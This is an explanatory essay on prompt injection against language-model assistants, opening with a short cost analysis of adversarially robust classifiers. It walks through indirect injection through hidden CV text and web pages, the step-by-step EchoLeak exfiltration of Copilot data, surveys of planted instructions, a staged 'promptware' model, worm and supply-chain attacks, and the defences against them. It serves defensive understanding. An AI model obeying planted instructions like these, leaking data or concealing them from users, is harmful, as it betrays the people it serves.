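### Is a robust model worth the cost?

Raff and colleagues argue that most organisations don't need a robust model, because few of them face adversarial attacks and cheaper measures can stop most of those. A robust model makes extra mistakes on ordinary inputs every day, while the attacks it prevents may be rare. Leaving aside the cost of training, it is worthwhile if:

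*p × g × cₐ > (1 − p) × z × cₙ*

- *p* is the share of inputs that are attacks.
- *g* is the reduction in the model's error rate on attacks.
- *z* is the increase in its error rate on ordinary inputs.
- *cₐ* and *cₙ* are the costs of an error on an attack and on an ordinary input.

In Raff and colleagues' example, an ordinary model is 95% accurate, 1% of inputs are attacks, and all errors cost the same. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model is equally accurate on attacks and other inputs. Even then, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worthwhile, which is less than one percentage point below the ordinary model's 95%.

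Real models lose more than that. For the network that Eykholt and colleagues trained with and without adversarial training, *g* is about 49 points and *z* about 10.5. If all errors are equally harmful, adversarial training would help overall only if attacks made up more than 17.5% of inputs, a share that few ordinary businesses come close to facing.

The calculation changes if successful attacks cost the defender more than ordinary errors. Raff and colleagues point out that someone who gets a loan by mistake may pay it back, while a fraudster may already have moved the money abroad. If a successful attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary error, the same network breaks even when only about 0.2% of inputs are attacks.

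Malware and fraud filters often face attacks that cause large losses, and opponents who make a living by evading them. The share of inputs that are attacks can also grow, because a criminal who finds a trick that works will use it again and may sell it to others, so a low attack rate today is weak evidence that a company can leave a known flaw unfixed.

Raff and colleagues accept much of this. They make exceptions for governments, banks and successful suppliers of models to other companies. They also consider robust methods one of the few realistic remedies for the weakness in Cylance's detector, because anyone could buy the product and take it apart. They disagree with advocates of robust models mainly about how many organisations are in this position.

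Developers can also make a malware detector more robust without adversarial training by using what they know about malware. In the invented detector that treated office text as a sign of safety, they could remove that feature. The ransomware would then keep its score of 2.0 however much text its author added. But a legitimate backup program with encryption code and three passages of office text would go from −1.0 to 0.5, raising the detector's estimate of the probability that it is malware from 27% to 62%. To avoid blocking it, the developers would need evidence of safety that is harder to fake, such as a valid digital signature from a known software company.

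## How do planted instructions hijack a language model, and what limits them?

A language model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, and nothing forces it to follow only the instructions. Anyone who can put text where a model will read it can therefore try to give it orders. Newer models resist this much better than older ones, but no training or filter is known to stop it completely. The most dependable protection is to limit what a model can do once it has read untrusted text. Most of the serious documented cases are researchers' demonstrations, and criminals seem to have done more damage by tampering with the software around models than by planting instructions.

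### One stream of text

Suppose a company uses a language model to screen job applications. The company instructs the model to summarise each CV and score it out of ten. One applicant uses white text on a white background to ask any AI reading the file for top marks. The screening program extracts the CV's text without its colours and places it after the company's instructions. The model then receives one sequence of words, some from the company and some from the applicant.

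Programs usually put markers between these parts, and developers train models to give the operator's part more weight. But the markers are part of the same sequence, and the extra weight is only a learned tendency. No separate mechanism checks who wrote an instruction before the model acts on it.

Databases have a similar weakness that programmers know how to fix. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form, perhaps in the surname box, and a badly written program passes it to the database, which runs it. Programmers prevent this by having the program send its own command and the surname separately, so the database never treats the surname as a command. Language models have no equivalent way to separate commands from data.

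The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that "prompt injection is not SQL injection", a phrase that *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) quotes with approval. The centre was concerned that developers who expect a fix like the one for SQL injection may wait for one that never comes. It advised them to make attacks harder and to design systems so that a successful attack does little harm. OpenAI acknowledged the same month that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

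### Typed and planted instructions

When the term "prompt injection" appeared in September 2022, it mostly meant tricks that people typed into chatbots themselves. A customer might get a shop's chatbot to abandon its instructions and write a poem, or to reveal the instructions. This usually affects only the customer's own conversation, but it can be costly if the chatbot controls something valuable. In November 2024, someone persuaded Freysa, an AI agent in charge of a cryptocurrency wallet, to hand over $47,000. (Freysa was a public contest, and its players were trying to do exactly that.)

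Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, pointed out that someone other than the user can carry out the attack. In what they named indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in a web page, email or file and waits for a user's assistant to read them, which makes the user the victim. They found that text on a web page could influence Bing's chatbot when a visitor used it to read the page, even if the visitor couldn't see the text.

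They also described less obvious places to plant instructions, such as images, shared code that a coding assistant reads, and text that a user copies from a website into a chatbot. One planted page can affect everyone whose assistant reads it. The attacker may not need to spell out the steps, because a capable model can work them out from a goal.

Planting instructions takes far less skill than altering an image to fool a classifier. The attacker needs only a sentence or two in plain language, without gradients or a substitute model.

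Some defences against hostile users do little against planted instructions. Banning accounts that repeatedly submit hostile requests does not help, because the account involved belongs to the victim. Training a model to refuse harmful requests may not help either, because the planted instruction can be for an action that is harmless in itself, such as searching a mailbox or displaying a picture.

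### How one email could leak a company's data

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that searches an employee's emails and files to answer questions about work. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found that a single email could make it leak confidential information, without the employee clicking on anything. They named the flaw EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, trace the attack in detail, and in outline it worked like this:

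1. The attacker emailed an employee. The email read like an ordinary business request to a person, but it contained instructions for Copilot. Microsoft had a classifier to catch planted instructions, and it missed these.
2. The employee later asked Copilot a question. Copilot searched for relevant material and retrieved the email along with confidential documents.
3. Following the planted instructions, Copilot put confidential information into the web address of a picture in its answer. A filter was supposed to remove outside links, but it overlooked a less common way of writing them.
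4. The employee's software tried to load the picture automatically, which sent the address, and the information in it, over the internet. The software loaded pictures only from approved sites, but one approved Microsoft service could pass requests on to other sites, including the attacker's.

The email also instructed Copilot not to mention it, so the employee would have seen at most a broken picture.

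The attack relied on Copilot following the instructions in the email, which is a weakness of language models. It also needed two ordinary gaps in web security, the flaw in the link filter (step 3) and the approved service (step 4). Closing either gap would have stopped the automatic leak, even if Copilot had still followed the instructions.

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025, so customers didn't have to do anything, and published the details in June. It rated the flaw critical, at 9.3 out of 10, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now removes such links and pictures from content that comes from outside, and that Microsoft reportedly added options to keep Copilot from using outside emails in some situations. Those options make Copilot less useful to some people, such as a salesperson who wants a summary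 of customers' emails.

Reddy and Gujral seem to go too far in calling EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection "being weaponized" to take data from a product in use. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against a customer. Willison (2025), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", describes EchoLeak as a variant of an attack that researchers had already shown in a dozen products. The main novelty was that the victim didn't have to click anything.

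Willison argues that this kind of theft requires access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out. The theft fails if any of these is missing. An assistant that reads untrusted web pages but has no access to private data has nothing to leak, though it can still give bad answers.

### What have people planted on the web?

In one of the first large surveys, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025 for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of planted instructions. They then weeded out tutorials, news articles and other harmless matches. With additional finds from two other search services, they had 15,387 planted instructions, which they sorted by apparent aim. Some had more than one:

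| Apparent aim | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Disrupting AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protecting personal information or copyrighted text from reuse | 4,093 |
| Revealing whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 |
| Replacing the model's task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promoting a product, website or person | 1,521 |
| Stealing data | 13 |

Most of these instructions appear to come from website owners annoyed by AI programs that copy their pages. In the main web archive, site owners had planted about 81% of the instructions themselves. Of the 13 aimed at data theft, nine were meant to make a model reveal its operator's instructions and four to make it reveal other secrets. Another 157 were meant to make a model run commands, some of them destructive, and 48 promoted a job candidate, much like the applicant's white text.

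Planted instructions were also rare, appearing on 9,676 pages in the archive, or about 8 in every million. People had mostly copied them from one another, so 54 basic wordings accounted for 95% of the total.

Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the instructions by asking 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them, giving each model every page in four formats. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 attempts (1.6%). Small models given only a page's plain text followed it 8% of the time, while commercial models whose details are secret followed it in 5 of 800 attempts (0.6%).

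The format mattered because plain text loses the signs that an instruction was hidden. Across all models, attacks succeeded 3.9% of the time with plain text and 1.1% with the page's full code. The lower figure is partly due to models failing to produce a usable summary, since the full code was often too long for them and about a fifth of the full-code attempts ended in an error. In six attempts, a model pointed out the planted instruction and then followed it.

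Google scanned the same web archive and also found mostly pranks, advertising and attempts to keep AI programs away. It saw few attempts at theft and no significant use of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google doesn't say how many there were, so the increase may be very few pages.

The planted instructions in smaller collections are more obviously criminal. Forcepoint, a security company, published ten from live websites, some meant to steal or destroy data, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*. Unit 42 found 22 ways of planting instructions and the first known attempt to use them to get an advertisement past an AI reviewer, according to OffSeq's *Web-Based Indirect Prompt Injection Observed in the Wild*.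 This attack has a clearer motive than most in the big surveys, because a scammer can make money from an approved advertisement.

Both large surveys began by searching for well-known phrases, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. The EchoLeak email avoided such phrases because Microsoft's classifier would have caught them. The archive also leaves out emails, private documents and most social media. The surveys are therefore good evidence that crude instructions on public pages are rare and mostly harmless, but they provide little evidence about targeted attacks on companies.

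### Do these attacks now resemble malware?

Brodt and colleagues think that the name "prompt injection" makes the problem sound smaller than it is. They propose "promptware", meaning malicious software written as prompts, and divide an attack into seven stages:

1. The attacker's text reaches the model.
2. It overcomes the model's restrictions.
3. It gets the model to find out what data and tools are available.
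4. It survives beyond one conversation, for example in the assistant's saved memory.
5. It fetches new orders from the attacker.
6. It spreads to other programs or people.
7. It does the intended harm, such as stealing data.

Researchers have demonstrated each of these stages at least once. Morris II, a worm built by researchers in March 2024, made AI email assistants copy its instructions into outgoing messages, which could then infect the recipients' assistants. In another demonstration, a calendar invitation made Google Assistant operate smart home devices and secretly start a video call.

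Brodt and colleagues counted the stages in 36 incidents and studies:

| Period | Cases | Two or three stages | Four stages | Five stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 6 | 9 | 6 |

By this table, 22 cases had at least four stages, though the paper's abstract says "at least twenty-one". None had more than five.

The stages are easier to reach than they sound. EchoLeak counts as a four-stage attack, although the attacker only had to send one email. It counts as surviving beyond one conversation because the email stayed in the mailbox, and as overcoming a restriction because Copilot combines outside emails with internal documents. A rise in the number of stages may therefore partly reflect new products that search mailboxes and remember conversations.

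The 36 cases are also mostly demonstrations, and researchers have good reason to try something more elaborate than the last published attack. Only one had the model explore its surroundings, and only two kept receiving new instructions through prompts. Some attacks that ran code on the victim's computer installed ordinary malware, which is probably easier to control.

The comparison with malware is still useful for designers. A planted instruction can trigger anything the assistant is able to do, and assistants now run programs, send emails and make purchases. Seven of the 21 most recent cases involved coding assistants, which often have access to passwords and can run commands. A company that assumes some attacks will get past the first stage can still prevent planted text from entering the assistant's memory or spreading through its outgoing mail. But the 36 cases don't show that criminals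 are running promptware campaigns.

### Attacks on the software around the model

Criminals have had clearer success attacking the add-ons, code libraries and settings files that connect models to other systems. Most of these attacks would have worked even if the model had ignored every planted instruction.

OpenClaw is an AI agent with extensive access to its user's computer, and people can extend it with add-ons called skills. In early 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group saw attackers distribute malicious programs disguised as skills. Once installed, these programs could run commands, download more malware and steal files. OpenClaw's public marketplace now uses VirusTotal to scan every skill and to block or flag suspicious ones.

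Skills can also carry planted instructions, so the two kinds of attack sometimes overlap. In a January 2026 demonstration listed by Brodt and colleagues, a skill file made Anthropic's Claude Cowork agent send a user's files to an attacker. The VirusTotal scan looks for unsafe instructions as well as malicious code.

The attack on LiteLLM, a widely used code library that lets a program work with models from several providers, affected people who may never have chosen to install anything unusual. In late March 2026, the criminal group TeamPCP, also known as UNC6780, claimed responsibility for compromising LiteLLM and several other projects, including a popular security scanner. The group inserted a program that stole cloud keys and other credentials from the systems where developers build their software, then made money from the stolen credentials through ransomware and extortion gangs.

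Mandiant responded to many break-ins linked to this campaign. Attackers have tampered with code libraries for years, but a library like LiteLLM is an especially good target because it handles a company's keys for several AI services.

In a third case, the North Korean group that used fake recruiters to lure cryptocurrency companies' staff got into the companies' internal code. It then changed the settings files for Claude Code, a coding assistant, so that starting it would download a backdoor called SOMBERMEME, according to Help Net Security. Developers often accept changes to settings files with little thought, but these files can start programs, so they need the same review as code.

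Google Threat Intelligence Group concluded in May that attackers had not yet made a breakthrough against the leading models' own protections and were using these older methods instead. If the older methods keep working, attackers have less reason to develop sophisticated prompt injections.

### Comparing the defences

Developers have four main ways to limit prompt injection. The evidence for them is uneven, particularly on how much usefulness each one costs:

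| Defence | Protection measured | Usefulness lost |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to ignore planted text | 3.7% of attacks on Claude Opus 5 in a browser still succeeded | Little, in the judgement of Brodt and colleagues |
| Adding filters for incoming text and risky actions | None succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios | Depends on false alarms, for which these tests give no rate |
| Asking the user to confirm | No comparable rate | Interruptions and delays |
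| Giving untrusted text no power to act | Blocks some attacks by design | Some tasks become harder or impossible |

### Training and filters

Figures published by Anthropic show that the success of prompt injection depends heavily on what the model is doing and how many times the attacker can try. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding test, according to VentureBeat. When it operated a computer through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with added safeguards.

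These figures also suggest that the model's weaknesses were uneven. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be:

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If attempts were independent, a *p* of 17.8% would give an 86% chance of at least one success within ten attempts. The actual rate was still below 79% after 200, so some attacks must have failed consistently while others succeeded quite easily. An attacker would do better to look for a situation where attacks succeed easily than to keep repeating a failed attack.

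In a general test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8, The Decoder reports. In a web browser, the rate for Opus 5 was 3.7% without added safeguards. The rate for Sonnet 5, a smaller model, was lower at 0.93%, so a more capable model isn't necessarily harder to hijack.

With Anthropic's added safeguards turned on, no browser attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios tested. One safeguard scans incoming text for planted instructions before the model reads it, and the other blocks dangerous actions. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real situations, the true share of vulnerable situations could be as high as about 2.3%. Real attackers will also look for situations that the testers didn't think of.

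Results from different tests can't be combined into one trend. Digital Applied (2026) reports that attacks on coding tasks succeeded 2.09% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.41% against Claude Fable 5, released in June. The success rate against the older Opus 4.6 was 0% in an earlier coding test. The later test was probably harder, since a newer model is unlikely to be so much more vulnerable. Anthropic has released newer models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, so none of these rates describes its latest ones.

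A low success rate can still be enough for an attacker who reaches many people. If 100,000 assistants read a page containing planted instructions and 0.1% follow them, the attacker has hijacked 100 assistants. But following the instructions does no harm if the assistant has nothing valuable to give away.

Filters also raise false alarms. In the web archive that Khodayari and colleagues searched, 57% of the matches for suspicious phrases were harmless. A classifier can do better than a list of phrases, but planted instructions are so rare that false alarms can still outnumber real detections, as with phishing filters. In a million typical pages, a classifier that caught all 8 with planted instructions and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the rest would flag about 1,000 harmless pages.

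The proportion would be different for a company under attack. A false alarm may do little harm if the assistant skips the page, but the assistant may also refuse to read an article about prompt injection that a security researcher wants summarized.

Attackers also adapt to defences. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported that attacks designed to beat particular published defences got past most of them, much as had happened with defences for image classifiers.

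### Asking the user

An assistant can ask the user before it sends an email, spends money or deletes a file. This works well if such actions are rare and the user can easily tell whether each one is right. Someone who asked for a summary of a web page and sees a request to transfer $500 will probably refuse.

Asking the user for approval works less well when the assistant asks many times a day, because people get used to approving. The important detail may also be easy to miss in the request. A user who wants to send a report to a colleague may approve the email without noticing that planted text has changed one letter of the address.

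Confirmation also covers only the actions that designers recognise as risky. In EchoLeak, the data left when the software loaded a picture, and few designers would think to ask permission for that. Brodt and colleagues consider confirmation a moderate burden on users and recommend it especially for important actions and for saving anything to the assistant's long-term memory. A false memory could influence every later conversation, so preventing one is worth an occasional question.

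### Giving untrusted text no power to act

The strongest designs assume that planted text will fool a model and make sure that a fooled model can't do much. CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, is a well-known example. Suppose that a user asks an assistant to send a document to the client whose address appears in yesterday's meeting notes. CaMeL handles this roughly as follows:

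1. One model reads only the user's request and writes a short program: find the notes, extract the address, find the document, send it.
2. A second model reads the notes and extracts the address. It has no tools, so an instruction planted in the notes can't make it send or delete anything.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and records where each piece of information came from.
4. Before sending, the software checks a set of rules. If the document is confidential and the address came from notes that an outsider could edit, it can refuse or ask the user.

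Planted text can still corrupt the address, but it can't add a new step to the program. Software applying fixed rules provides the protection, so it doesn't depend on a model recognising the attack. This defence is the closest equivalent to the separation of commands from data that protects databases from SQL injection.

CaMeL makes an assistant less flexible. In its designers' tests, it completed somewhat fewer tasks than an unprotected agent. It is least suited to open-ended requests, such as "do whatever this email asks", because the first model can't plan the steps without reading the email. Someone also has to write the rules and update them when the assistant gets new tools. Brodt and colleagues judge that this kind of separation makes a system much less useful and takes a lot of engineering work.

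Simpler designs offer some of the same protection. An assistant can commit to a plan before it reads any outside text, so that planted instructions can't make it call new tools during that task. Researchers have got around this by planting an instruction that takes effect only when the user sends another message, after the original plan has ended. A company can also limit an assistant's access to what each task needs. An assistant that summarises web pages, for instance, doesn't need to read the user's mailbox.

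None of these designs can guarantee that an answer hasn't been manipulated. The model that screens job applications has to base its score on the CV, so a sentence the applicant plants there can change the score. The company can stop the model from sending emails or opening other applicants' files, but someone still has to read the CV to be sure the score is fair.
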